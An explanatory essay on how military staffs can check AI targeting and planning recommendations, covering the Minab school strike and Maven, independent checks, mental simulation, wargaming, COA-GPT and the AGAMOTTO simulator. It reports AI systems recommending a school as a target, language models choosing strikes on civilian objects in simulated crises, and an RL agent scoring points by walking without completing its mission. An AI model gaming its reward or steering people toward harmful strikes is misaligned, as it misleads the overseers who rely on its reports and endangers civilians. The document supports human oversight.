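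The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), shows that the building was once inside the military compound. A wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016.

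US records were apparently out of date. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), Bloomberg reported that military databases still identified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Klare reports that Central Command's preliminary assessment also found that US intelligence maps did not show the building had long since passed into civilian use. The Decoder refers to flaws in two databases, MIDB and MARS, and to a delayed transition. Its headline adds that the military missed a note saying one of its targets was a school. If so, the military already had the correct information, but it did not reach the people choosing targets. When Bloomberg asked about the flaws, the Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees both databases, did not address them directly and pointed to the thorough work of its analysts.

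If the wall marks the time when the school separated from the base, the record was 10 to 13 years out of date. Any clear satellite image from 2017 onwards should have shown the wall. A wall does not prove that a building is a school, but it would have given a reviewer a good reason to look further. Because the building was a fixed target, analysts could have checked it weeks before the war.

Accounts of AI's part in the strike have shifted. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that a common kind of human error was more likely. Albergotti's sources in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) agreed. By the autumn, Bloomberg was reporting that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*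 (2026).

Bloomberg also spoke to officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. According to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), they named flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes of the strike. The article comes from a partisan newsletter, and its headline names only AI, although the officials listed four causes. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), a summary for the Ukrainian outlet Focus, also lists outdated data and satellite images alongside Maven.

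The March and September accounts may both be right. People could have left an outdated entry in the database, Maven could have recommended the site because of that entry, and other people could have accepted the recommendation. But the public does not know whether the site would have been on the target list without Maven, whether anyone looked at a recent image, or how long the review took. Common Dreams reported that Democratic lawmakers asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in March whether Maven had identified the school and, "If so, did a human verify the accuracy of this target?" Hegseth's office referred press questions about AI's role to Central Command, which declined to comment because of the investigation.

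Other comments have been about who made the decision. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human made the final call in Minab. Admiral Cooper had said much the same about the whole campaign in March, when the US had made 5,500 strikes in 11 days, according to *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026). Both may well be correct, but a person can make the final decision and still rely on a ten-year-old record.

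*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with two earlier US strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one in 2021 that killed 10 civilians. The comparison gives reason to doubt that the school would have been safe without AI. It does not rule out that AI made things worse, for instance by helping staff prepare 1,000 targets for a single day. Opinio Juris argues that asking only whether an AI system mistook a school for a military target is too narrow, because the system is one part of a larger targeting process.

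The United States has not officially accepted responsibility. President Trump at first blamed Iran and later said he did not know enough to assign blame. WYSU's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reports that the Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March, after a preliminary assessment pointed to a US missile. Cooper later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

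Central Command received the investigators' findings in April. In a CNN report carried by KEYT, an official attributed the delay since then to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon publish the findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In September, three Democratic senators asked that inspectors general get unrestricted access to both the Minab and the ship cases (IANS, *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, 2026).

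*Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026), a hostile retelling of a mid-October Bloomberg story, says Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect the report to be published before the midterm elections on 3 November, although it had been nearly finished for months. On 23 October, EconoTimes still described the inquiry as unpublished.

### What changed in Maven

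Bloomberg reported on 22 September that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike (Keating and The Yeshiva World both summarise the article). Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target before recommending it, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has also added more open-source intelligence about civilian activity near targets and tightened the procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before a strike.

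These changes closely match the steps of a manual check. For a site like Minab, the software might compare a database entry that reads "naval facility" with a recent image and a public map, find a wall and the name of a school, and warn an analyst. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts had hoped for this kind of automatic comparison with services like Google Maps. An enemy who learned of it could exploit it, because anyone who can edit a public map can label a barracks as a school. When a warning appears, a person should therefore look at the building before deciding what it is.

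The software could save analysts a lot of time. Spending 20 minutes checking each of 1,000 targets by hand would take 333 hours. If the software flagged 5 percent of them, analysts could check those 50 in about 17 hours. The danger is that nobody would look at the other 950, some of which might be wrong in ways the software cannot detect. Spot checks on a few dozen unflagged targets would give at least a rough idea of how many errors the software misses.

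Maven also cannot correct outdated information in the military's authoritative databases. If an analyst sees the warning, confirms that the building is a school and removes it from the strike list, the database will still list it as a naval facility. A month later, another headquarters could select the same building as a target from that database, and its staff would again depend on a warning and on someone who takes it seriously. To remove the error, the analyst has to report it to the people who maintain the database, and someone has to confirm that they changed the entry. That takes staff, and the officials in Bloomberg's investigation listed staffing cuts among the causes of the strike.

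Neither summary of Bloomberg's article gives the number of errors the new features have caught, and some defence officials and outside experts still worry that old intelligence could lead to another deadly mistake. Maven's earlier record gives little reassurance, because *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation of early US use of military AI in Somalia for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that AI reduced harm. Civilian harm rose when AI came into use there, though other changes, such as more frequent strikes, can also increase it.

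An article on Völkerrechtsblog argues that when armed forces build AI into targeting, their legal duty to verify targets includes taking precautions to ensure that the system itself is accurate and reliable. On that view, checking Maven's output for each target would not be enough if its users knew that its database was years out of date.

### When two checks count as one

Two people who check a recommendation against the same source will tend to miss the same errors. Suppose 100 recommendations are wrong. In 50 of them the database is out of date, and in the other 50 the software has misread good data. A reviewer who relies on the database catches 80 percent of the misreadings and none of the outdated entries. That is 40 errors caught and 60 missed. What a second check adds depends on where its information comes from:

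| Second check | Extra errors caught | Total caught out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Another reviewer using the same database | 8 | 48 |
| A fully independent check that catches 40 percent of errors of either kind | 24 | 64 |
| New imagery that reveals 30 of the 50 outdated entries and no misreadings | 30 | 70 |

The second reviewer is as good as the first and works just as hard, but catches only 8 more errors, because 50 of the 60 that remain can't be detected by anyone using that database. Even a hundred more reviewers using it would not bring the total caught above 50. Checking new imagery is the weakest of the three checks on its own, catching 30 of 100 errors, but it is the best one to add because it can catch errors the first reviewer could not see.

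A unit can apply this by asking of each reviewer, "What would you have seen that the others did not?" At Minab, three officers could have approved the target in turn, and their approvals would have been worth little more than one if all three read the same entry. (Whether anything like that happened is unknown.)

The same reasoning applies when one AI system checks another. Asking a chatbot whether it is sure of its answer adds very little, because the same model usually works from the same information. A second copy of the model may catch a misread manifest, since a model does not make the same mistake every time. But if the database lists a school as a naval base, both copies will probably repeat the error.

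A model from a different company is a somewhat better check, but it may have learned from much of the same text and images, so it may fail in the same places. A unit can measure this by giving both models 1,000 questions whose answers it already knows. If each model gets 100 wrong and their errors are unrelated, both should be wrong on about 10 of the same questions. If both are wrong on 70, the second model can expose at most 30 of the first one's 100 errors, rather than the 90 or so expected from its 90 percent accuracy.

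A second AI system is a more useful check when it works from different evidence and does not see the first system's answer. In the ship case, an analyst could have given another model only the manifest and asked it to list the cargo, quoting the line for each item. Anyone preparing the boarding could then have read the line that supposedly described nuclear components. For a building, the second system could describe last month's image before it receives the database entry. If the description and the entry disagree, a person should open the image.

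## Thinking through what would happen if the recommendation were followed

A recommendation can pass every check of its evidence and still be bad advice. For example, the software may locate the target correctly but choose a weapon that cannot hit it in that day's weather. To find such a flaw, a reviewer can imagine carrying out the plan step by step and look for a step that would fail. Psychologists call this mental simulation. It needs no equipment, so people can do it when there is no time to use a computer.

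### How fire officers test an idea

Much of what psychologists know about this comes from US Army-funded research on firefighters. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 officers, with an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 difficult incidents. They identified 156 points at which an officer could have acted differently, and at 132 of these the officer had decided in less than a minute. In 127 cases, the officers recognised the situation as a familiar type and knew what to do. They deliberately compared options in only 18 cases and had to invent a response in the other 11.

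Klein (1997), in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*, sets out the theory that came from this, the recognition-primed decision model. A commander recognises a situation as typical, which brings to mind a goal, some signs to watch for, what should happen next and a usual response. In simple cases the commander acts at once. In harder ones, the commander first imagines carrying out the response in this particular place. If it works there in imagination, the commander gives the order. If it runs into a problem, the commander tries to repair it, and if that fails, considers the next most typical response. The aim is to find the first option that works, which may not be the best one.

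The expectations can matter as much as the plan. In one incident, an officer led a crew into a burning house and sprayed water at what seemed to be the source of the fire. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was getting very hot but was oddly quiet. The officer did not know why, but ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire was in the basement. The officer credited a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues think the officer noticed that the heat, the sound and the effect of the water together did not fit the pattern of an ordinary house fire.

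Researchers have found the same pattern elsewhere. By Klein's count, the model accounts for 50 to 95 percent of decisions by experienced people in several fields, including tank platoon leaders and brigade planners. Officers on US Navy cruisers who were deciding what to do about unidentified aircraft compared options less than 5 percent of the time. In another test, 16 skilled chess players each looked at four difficult positions and said the first move that came to mind. Grandmasters had rated 41 of those 64 moves playable, compared with only about one in six of all legal moves.

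This is good evidence of how experienced people decide, but much weaker evidence that they decide well. The fire study relied on officers' memories, sometimes of fires more than five years earlier. The interviewers often had to infer what the alternatives had been, and nobody formally tested whether two people would classify the same decision the same way. The researchers did not set out to judge whether the decisions were correct, though they noticed some errors. They had no category for mental simulation, so the counts don't show how often an officer imagined an option before acting, or how often that prevented a mistake. The chess test has an objective standard but measures only first ideas, and 23 of the 64 were not good.

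In Klein's model, a fire officer's option comes from the officer's own experience and is usually workable for that reason. A commander using AI software may be given an option that he or she has never seen work, and so has to catch more errors than the fire officer when imagining what would happen if it were followed.

### Four questions to ask

A reviewer can turn Klein's model into a short procedure:

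1. If the system's reading is true, what else should we see?
2. If we act, what happens at each step?
3. If it is wrong, what happens, and can we undo it?
4. What would make us stop?

A reviewer can test the claim behind the recommendation by asking what else should be visible if it is true, as the fire officer did without meaning to. If a vehicle is a missile launcher preparing to fire, a crew and a support truck should probably be nearby. The reviewer then has to look for them, because expecting them does not show that they are there.

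The reviewer tests the plan by going through it step by step, naming who does each step, what they need, and what might stop them. Most of the problems are hard to see in a step as broad as "engage the target", so it helps to split it until each step depends on only one or two things.

A unit can judge how much more checking is worthwhile by asking what would happen if the recommendation were wrong. A drone sent to the wrong road can turn round with the loss of ten minutes, but a missile strike can't be undone. When there is time for only one question, this is usually the one to ask, because if the mistake would be easy to reverse, the unit can act and watch what happens.

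A commander can turn a doubt into an instruction by asking what would make them stop, for example "abort if anyone sees a civilian vehicle inside the wall". The instruction is useless unless someone is watching the area inside the wall and can contact the pilot.

### Assuming that the first answer is wrong

People tend to imagine their plans working. In *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making*, Cohen, Freeman and Thompson (1998) devised a method for US Navy officers that forces them to imagine a plan failing. In four steps, officers build a story around their first assessment, test it against what is known, judge how much it relies on assumptions, and plan for the possibility that it is wrong.

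They illustrate it with an incident in the Gulf of Sidra, off Libya. An aircraft appeared on a US ship's radar at close range, flew towards the ship and did not answer the radio. The tactical action officer suspected an attack by a Libyan pilot who had flown in low to surprise them. But then the aircraft began to circle, and it was not using its radar. The officer supposed that the radar had broken, but this was hard to believe because an attacker with a broken radar would hardly circle in plain view. The captain tried a different story, in which a friendly pilot with a broken radio was badly flying the triangular pattern that signals a return to the fleet. This story also needed assumptions, but they were easier to believe. The captain accepted it, kept the weapons ready in case it was wrong, and turned out to be right.

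*Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment* (Cohen, Freeman and colleagues, 1996) describes an exercise for exposing hidden assumptions. The trainers ask an officer to imagine a crystal ball that is never wrong. They say it shows that the officer's conclusion is false even though the observations are real, and the officer has to explain how that could be. They then say the explanation is wrong too and ask for another. One Army officer was certain where an enemy would cross a river, because the place was close, shallow and well hidden. The exercise produced nine ways that could be wrong, including that the enemy might expect defenders there or might not need to cross the river at all. The class then went through the list and could dismiss some possibilities as implausible and ask for intelligence on others. For the rest, they could change the plan, prepare a fallback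 or accept the risk.

The premortem, usually credited to Klein, does the same for a plan. The staff assume that the plan has failed, and each person explains why. In Cohen and colleagues' version, the crystal ball shows that the troops tried everything in the plan but did not achieve the goal. Staff should write down their explanations before anyone speaks, or the most senior person's explanation will probably influence the others.

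Cohen and colleagues advise officers to make these checks only when the risk of delay is acceptable, a mistake would be serious, and something about the situation is unfamiliar or doesn't fit. Otherwise, officers should act immediately. They also found that less experienced officers stopped deliberating once their ship was within the official range of the enemy's weapons. More experienced officers gave themselves more time to think by asking at what range this enemy had fired in the past and what it would have to do before firing.

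Cohen and colleagues tested the method on 95 officers in two studies. They showed the officers simulated radar displays and paused them to ask questions. In the first study, 40 officers had 90 minutes of training and 20 others did something else. In the second, 35 officers trained in two sessions, and the researchers compared their answers before and after the training.

| Measure | First study: trained v. untrained | Second study: after v. before |
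|---|---|---|
| Pieces of conflicting evidence noticed per pause | 1.4 v. 0.9 | 2.6 v. 1.6 |
| Possible assessments suggested per pause | 3.6 v. 3.3 (not significant) | 3.8 v. 2.7 |
| Agreement with an expert, scenario where training helped | 77% v. 43% | 81% v. 60% |
| Agreement with an expert, other scenario | No change | No change |
| Confidence | Up 12.5% (not significant) | Up 20% (borderline) |

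The training clearly made officers notice more details that did not fit. It improved their conclusions in some scenarios but not others, and "improved" meant agreeing more with the one retired officer who had written the scenarios. The second study had no untrained group, so some of its gains may have come from practice with the simulator. The researchers were also testing their own method.

The Army test gave weaker results. It compared 29 trained officers at one base with 8 untrained officers at another. A quarter of the trained officers' arguments were irrelevant to the assessment they were judging, compared with 39 percent of the untrained officers' arguments. The trained officers did not produce significantly more or significantly better arguments, although their conclusions were more accurate on some problems. Eight people are too few for a reliable comparison, and the two bases may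 have differed in other ways.

In all three studies, the officers judged what an enemy or an unidentified aircraft was doing. The studies therefore provide little evidence on whether a premortem finds more flaws in a plan, and none on how well either technique works when the first assessment comes from AI.

### Infrared weapons on a cloudy day

In the DASH-2 experiment, AI tools that matched weapons to targets made the kind of error that mental simulation should catch. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes Major General Claude's example of software that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* also reports that some plans proposed infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. Claude was illustrating a type of mismatch, and neither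 article describes a particular plan or reports how long a person took to notice the problem.

In an invented example, the software recommends that an aircraft flying at 6,000 metres attack a parked radar truck with an infrared-guided missile. There is solid cloud at 2,000 metres. The missile steers towards heat, and thick cloud blocks most of the heat.

The reviewer begins by asking what else should be visible if the truck is real. There should be an antenna, a warm engine and perhaps a generator. A drone flying below the cloud finds all of them, so the recommendation passes. The reviewer then goes through the steps:

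| Step | What it needs | Is it there? |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft reaches its firing position | Fuel and open airspace | Yes |
| The missile's sensor finds the truck | A clear view of the truck's heat | No, the cloud is in the way |
| The missile flies to the truck | The same view until impact | Not until it is below the cloud |
| The crew confirms the hit | A view of the ground | Not from this aircraft |

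The flaw appears at the second step. We estimate that each step takes about 10 seconds and looking up the weather takes another 20, so the whole exercise takes a minute. A reviewer who already knows about the cloud could find the flaw in a few seconds by asking what the missile has to see.

The other two questions are less useful here. If the recommendation is wrong, the crew may waste a missile and alert the enemy, who can drive the truck away. Worse, the missile might steer towards another heat source, and nobody could undo that. From this the crew can see that the plan deserves a check, but not what is wrong with it. Asking what would make us stop might produce the rule "do not fire unless the sensor has found the truck". Following that rule would save the missile, but the aircraft would already have made the trip.

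The reviewer can now try to repair the plan, as Klein's commanders do. The aircraft could fly below the cloud, which might bring it within reach of anti-aircraft guns. It could carry a weapon that steers to satellite coordinates, which would work against a parked truck but miss if the truck drove off. Or the reviewer could wait for the weather to clear. Any of these repairs changes what the plan depends on, so the reviewer has to go through the steps again. With the satellite-guided weapon, for example, the second step depends on the truck's exact position rather than on the cloud.

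Once someone has found this flaw in one plan, a crew can at once filter out all the others that have it. If 100 of the roughly 300 solutions to a DASH-2 problem used infrared weapons, checking them individually, at a minute each, would take an hour and 40 minutes.

### Where imagination misleads

Mental simulation suits the cloud example because the flaw is in how the plan works. It is a much poorer test of a factual claim. Someone who believed the Minab school was a naval facility and imagined the strike beforehand would have found no fault with the plan, because the missile would hit and destroy the building, as it did. Only asking what else should be visible might have helped. A working naval facility should have guards and military vehicles, and no children arriving in the morning, but checking this would have required a recent picture.

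A story can also make people more confident without giving them any new evidence. Detail makes a plan easier to picture and so easier to believe, but every extra step is another chance to fail. If a plan has six steps, each with a 90 percent chance of working independently of the others, each step looks safe on its own, but the whole plan has only a 53 percent chance of working.

In both Navy studies, confidence tended to rise after training, but accuracy improved in only one of the two scenarios in each. Cohen and colleagues were pleased that confidence did not fall, since they had feared the training might make officers indecisive. Their averages combine the scenarios, so they don't show whether confidence also rose where accuracy did not improve. If it did, some officers became more confident without becoming more accurate. A reviewer who feels more certain after thinking a recommendation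 through should be able to name a new observation or a specific objection that the thinking ruled out. This matters more when a language model has written the account of what would happen, because it can fluently describe a successful strike whether or not the target is real.

The reviewer may also adopt the system's framing. Someone who reads "missile launcher" on the screen will picture a launcher, and may mistake a crane for part of it. The Navy trainers dealt with this by using the crystal ball exercise to test both interpretations of an incident. They described two Iranian fighters that circled near a US cruiser in broad daylight and repeatedly locked their radar on it. Trainees first had to assume the aircraft were hostile and explain the circling, then assume they were not and explain the radar. (In the real incident, the captain decided that the pilots were harassing the ship, and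 prepared its defences anyway.) A reviewer with two minutes could likewise spend one of them assuming the software's label is wrong and trying to explain the evidence.

Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, also suggests that the software show its recommendation but hide its confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgment. An analyst who sees "94 percent" first may treat that number as the starting point and adjust too little. Hiding the score would remove only part of the framing, because the analyst would still see the recommendation.

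Inexperience is a harder problem to fix. Klein thinks novices with enough time are better off comparing options systematically, because they lack the experience that recognition depends on. In the Navy interviews, less experienced officers often judged an aircraft only by its speed, height, distance and direction. Experienced officers also asked why this country would attack this ship with this type of aircraft.

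Experience also covers only some kinds of situation. Klein and colleagues studied a fire at an oil pumping station that took about a week to contain. The local firefighters had never dealt with anything like it, and they relied on recognition in only 10 of the 22 decisions there, compared with 117 of 134 in the other incidents studied. An officer with 20 years' service could be in the same position when an AI tool proposes an unfamiliar kind of operation.

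Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, said at a conference covered by Air & Space Forces Magazine that keeping AI to narrow uses lets operators retain "a fairly good intuition" of what the results should look like. That is sensible, but it gives up some of AI's potential benefits, because plans that no human would have thought of are also the hardest for a human to check. A novice can still go through the steps of such a plan and ask a specialist about the unclear ones, such as what a missile's infrared sensor has to detect.

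### The options that never reach the commander

These checks test only the option the reviewer is shown. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports Special Operations Command, argues that the missing options are the bigger danger. When software ranks targets and shows only the top one, the commander can approve or refuse it but cannot choose a different one from the list. Talbert distinguishes this from automation bias, in which the commander has at least seen the other targets. Training people to be more sceptical might help with that bias, but it would not show them the missing options.

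In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) similarly distinguishes systems that display battlefield data from systems, such as Maven, that suggest courses of action and so reshape the decision. Drinkall also ran 90 simulated crises with three language models in the role of national decision-makers. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. These models are now old, and they were playing a game rather than advising an officer. Still, the gap suggests that a headquarters could see different options depending on which model it had bought.

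Talbert proposes that military doctrine specify when a system must show competing hypotheses, alternative targets or its own uncertainty, even if that takes longer. Talbert would require this mainly for deliberate strikes and other decisions with irreversible consequences, and accepts that missile defence may leave no time for it. In the truck example, the screen might read "radar truck, possibly a decoy" and list the observation that would tell the two apart, such as heat from a running generator. When the system recommends a plan, the screen might also show the best option of a different kind, which could be to wait.

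Talbert argues this as a practitioner and offers no experiment to support it. Klein's research seems to conflict with the argument, because experienced commanders rarely compare options and often manage well anyway. But a fire officer's single option comes from years of seeing what works, and the officer can usually think of another if it fails. A commander who receives a single option from software may have neither advantage.

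More options also take longer to review, and ten options could be as unhelpful as one. A reasonable compromise is to show the recommendation with one serious alternative. Commanders can add another by noting their own first idea before they open the software's list, which takes a few seconds. If the list doesn't include their idea, they can ask why.

However, a system can only offer alternatives it has found. Talbert describes an exercise in which the team playing the enemy used AI to watch a hotel's security cameras. When a man left by a side exit with his head down and in a simple disguise, the software failed to recognise him and gave that camera a low priority. A list of its next-best matches would probably have shown other people on other cameras. The team found him only because a different sensor later suggested he had left the building, and an analyst rewound the video and recognised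 his uneven walk.

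## Trying a recommendation out before committing to it

Someone who thinks a plan through alone has to imagine the enemy's response, and may well imagine one the plan can survive. With more time, a unit can let another person or a computer choose that response. It can also compare the software's advice with what people decide on their own, or carry out a small part of the advice and see what happens. Each of these methods is riskier than the one before. The times below are rough because they depend on the size of the unit and the plan.

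| Way of trying advice out | Time needed | Error it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wargame or simulation | 15 minutes or so for one event, hours for a whole plan | A step that fails once the enemy responds | A false fact that the plan and the game both rely on |
| Running the system alongside people | Days or weeks, before the unit depends on it | How often the system is wrong, and in which cases | Errors that people and system share |
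| Small reversible step | Minutes for a drone, up to hours for a reserve | A wrong fact on the ground, or a move that takes too long | Whether the later, irreversible step will work |

### Playing the plan against an opponent

In a staff wargame, officers go through a plan in turns around a map. One speaks for the friendly forces and another, usually from the intelligence section, plays the enemy commander. The Marine Corps Association's *Marine Corps Planning Web* divides each turn into four parts. The friendly side describes what its units do and what they should achieve (the action). The enemy player describes the response and the likely outcome when the forces meet (the reaction). Someone then describes what civilians in the area do. Finally, the friendly side says what else it needs to do and what resources it needs, and changes the plan if necessary (the counteraction). The staff records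 each turn on a worksheet.

Few staffs have time to play through a whole plan this way, so they pick critical events, such as a river crossing, and a way of dividing up the map. They can work through the map in strips (the belt method), follow one route from start to finish (avenue in depth), or look at a single small area (the box), which is usually quickest. An instructor with 17 years at the US Army's staff college writes in Small Wars Journal that students and instructors routinely struggle with these choices.

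From the Green Notebook's *Field Grade Tales From a Former OC/T* (2018) calls wargaming important and often overlooked. It describes planners who hurry to draw their own units on the map, often without regard to where they expect the enemy, while the rest of the staff barely understands the plan. The staff could understand an AI-drafted plan even less, because none of them wrote it. The Center for Army Lessons Learned warns that early errors cause more and more trouble as planning continues, so a short wargame on the first draft may be more useful than a long one on the finished order.

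In an invented example, software drafts a plan for a battalion to take a village across a river. One company crosses the only bridge at 05:00, and the others follow an hour later. The reserve waits 12 kilometres from a ford. Each step looks feasible.

The operations officer describes the company crossing and entering the village. The officer playing the enemy lets it cross and then destroys the bridge behind it. The company has enough ammunition to hold out for an hour. The reserve, moving at 15 kilometres an hour, needs 48 minutes to reach the ford and another 30 to cross, so it arrives 18 minutes too late. The staff moves the reserve to 4 kilometres from the ford, which cuts the total to 46 minutes and seems to solve the problem.

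But the villagers have started to flee over the same ford, and their cars halve the reserve's speed on the road. The reserve now needs 62 minutes, 2 minutes too long. If it waits 2 kilometres from the ford, it needs 46 minutes even in traffic. The staff then has to play another turn, because an enemy who sees vehicles that close to the ford may guess their purpose.

Software can try many more enemy replies than one officer can. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in 50 made-up scenarios. The friendly side won 46 times against a single enemy plan, but 41 times when the program drew eight enemy plans and kept the highest-scoring one. A plan tested against only one reply therefore probably looks safer than it is. The study used a simple random generator to write the plans and a crude combat model, so its results don't show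 how large the drop would be in a real headquarters.

### COA-GPT and its successors

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), a paper from the US Army's research laboratory, describes an early system that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 models to write plans and then simulates them. The model received extracts from military doctrine, the mission, the terrain and the position of every unit, and produced plans within seconds. A commander could choose one and ask for changes in ordinary English. The system then played out the plan in a modified version of StarCraft II, a science-fiction strategy game whose siege tanks stood in for Abrams tanks. In the scenario, sixteen friendly units had to cross a river by any of four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and take an objective.

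Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans with each version of the system and played each plan ten times. After human feedback, the best version scored an average of 3.4 percent lower than a human expert. However, COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the expert or the older AI methods did, a weakness that would have been hard to see in the written plan. Goecks and Waytowich suspect this happened because each unit received one order at the start and followed it to the end, while the expert steered the units throughout.

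The test had its own weaknesses. The game is mostly deterministic, so ten plays of one plan come out much alike, and 50 plays provide little more evidence than five. The enemy units defended fixed positions or flew a fixed patrol, and fired at whatever came within range, so the simulation had hardly any of what wargamers call reaction. Goecks and Waytowich planned to add an enemy commander with intentions.

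In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major, objects to the game's scoring, which gives 10 points for each enemy unit destroyed or friendly unit that crosses a bridge and takes away 10 for each friendly unit lost. Gallitelli compares this to the body counts US forces used to measure progress in Vietnam. Losing 8 of the 16 units while destroying 10 enemy ones earns 20 points, as much as getting two units across a bridge without a fight. Gallitelli also points out that the system's plans assume every unit's exact position is known, so they may be perfect only in the simulated world. A staff can partly correct for the scoring by reading the casualty figures separately, but this doesn't account for uncertainty about where units are.

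Researchers have since worked on both the opponent and the planning process. *IFPV* (2026) combines plans from language models with a more demanding simulation and uses the results as feedback. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) says that most studies focus on the technology and do not systematically analyse the steps military staffs follow when planning. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) cites COA-GPT and deals with air missions.

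### AGAMOTTO, a simulator for squad leaders

The leader of a ten-person squad has no staff to play the enemy. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026), a paper from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, describes a prototype that would give such leaders a simulator.

The leader marks the squad, its route and the expected enemy in the Tactical Assault Kit, a map and planning tool that US forces already use widely. AGAMOTTO turns these markings into messages in a standard military format and sends them to a combat simulator called RIDE, which recreates the situation on a three-dimensional copy of the terrain. Corbett used a copy of Razish, a mock village at the Army's training centre at Fort Irwin, California. The simulator ran on a $4,000 to $5,000 desktop computer, to represent what a small unit might have nearby.

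Corbett set a six-hour limit for getting a result, which is about as long as squads and platoons have to plan. Six hours is too long for an analyst with 7 minutes, but it could suit a patrol that leaves the next morning.

The prototype has two modes. It can play back the leader's own plan, or it can search for a better one by reinforcement learning, in which a program controls the simulated squad, tries out moves and gradually favours those that earn points. Corbett gave it the task of destroying an enemy squad, with these rewards:

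| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Whole enemy unit killed (success) | +5 |
| Whole friendly squad killed (failure) | −5 |
| One enemy killed | +0.45 |
| One friendly soldier killed | −0.50 |
| Squad moves closer to the enemy | +0.002 per decision |
| Squad moves away from the enemy | −0.0008 per decision |
| Squad hits an obstacle | −0.002 |
| Run reaches 5,000 steps | 0, and the run ends |

During playback, the simulated squad appeared in the right place and followed the leader's route. A leader could use the playback to estimate how long the march would take and at what range the shooting would start.

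The search for better plans did not work. After 3.8 hours, with the simulation running at 50 times normal speed, the scores had settled, but the squad never destroyed the enemy. Corbett then ran four more tests, changing one training setting at a time. All finished within four hours, but none produced a successful attack. In the three tests with the highest average scores, between 7.75 and 8.66, the squad killed no enemy and lost no soldiers.

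Corbett thinks the training probably settled too early on a mediocre solution. The reward table suggests one reason. If nobody died, nearly all of those points must have come from moving closer to the enemy. A squad that gets closer at each of 5,000 decisions earns 10 points, while killing all ten enemy soldiers earns 9.5 and ends the run. Even stepping forwards and backwards for a whole run earns about 3. The program could therefore score well just by walking. A leader who saw only the score might think this was a good plan, so the screen should also show whether the squad completed its mission.

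Soldiers in the simulator can't enter buildings or take cover in them, which is a serious omission in a village. They can't scout ahead, fly a drone or call for artillery, and they move in set formations instead of covering one another. Corbett simulated no vehicles and did not use RIDE's weather effects. The paper concedes that this can make the results shallow, but argues that movement times, firing ranges and possible casualties would still help a leader plan. The movement times seem the most trustworthy of these, while the casualty estimates could be badly wrong because the simulated troops can't take cover indoors.

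Corbett hopes to shorten the search by starting from the leader's own plan and letting the program improve on it. Nobody has tested this yet, and it would make the program a less independent check, because the search would begin with the leader's ideas about how to attack. AGAMOTTO could save leaders planning time, or it could add to their work, since they would have to set up scenarios and interpret the results. Its effect on workload is also untested, but Corbett plans an in-person study of the time and mental effort involved.

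### Running the system alongside people

A unit can also let a system make recommendations on real work while the staff decides without seeing them. Someone later compares both sets of answers with what turned out to be true. The staff must record its decisions before seeing the recommendations, or the comparison will partly measure how often people copied the machine.

The Air Force's DASH experiments did something similar, comparing crews' work with and without AI tools in a simulated battle. In DASH-2, according to the U.S. Department of War, one algorithm needed only a single change to give many more valid recommendations. It is much better to learn this before anyone acts on the advice. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports quicker decisions in one of the Air Force's further tests in 2026, and *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH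 Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) covers another DASH experiment that September.

A silent trial has to be fairly long. If 1 recommendation in 50 is wrong, a unit that checks 50 of them has a 36 percent chance of seeing no errors. It needs to check about 150 to bring that chance down to 5 percent. If the supplier replaces the underlying model, the unit has to start the trial again.

The comparison works best for claims that someone can later check, such as whether a vehicle was a launcher. It is much less useful for plans. If the staff chose the southern route and the software recommended the northern one, nobody will find out how the northern route would have gone. Agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the staff and the software may have used the same outdated map. Someone should therefore investigate a few of the agreements as well as the disagreements.

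Using a system can also change people's opinion of it without showing them how accurate it is. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH-3, told Henley that she began as a sceptic and came to trust the tools more, although some of their output was only "about 80% solutions". Users should learn from a trial what such output usually lacks.

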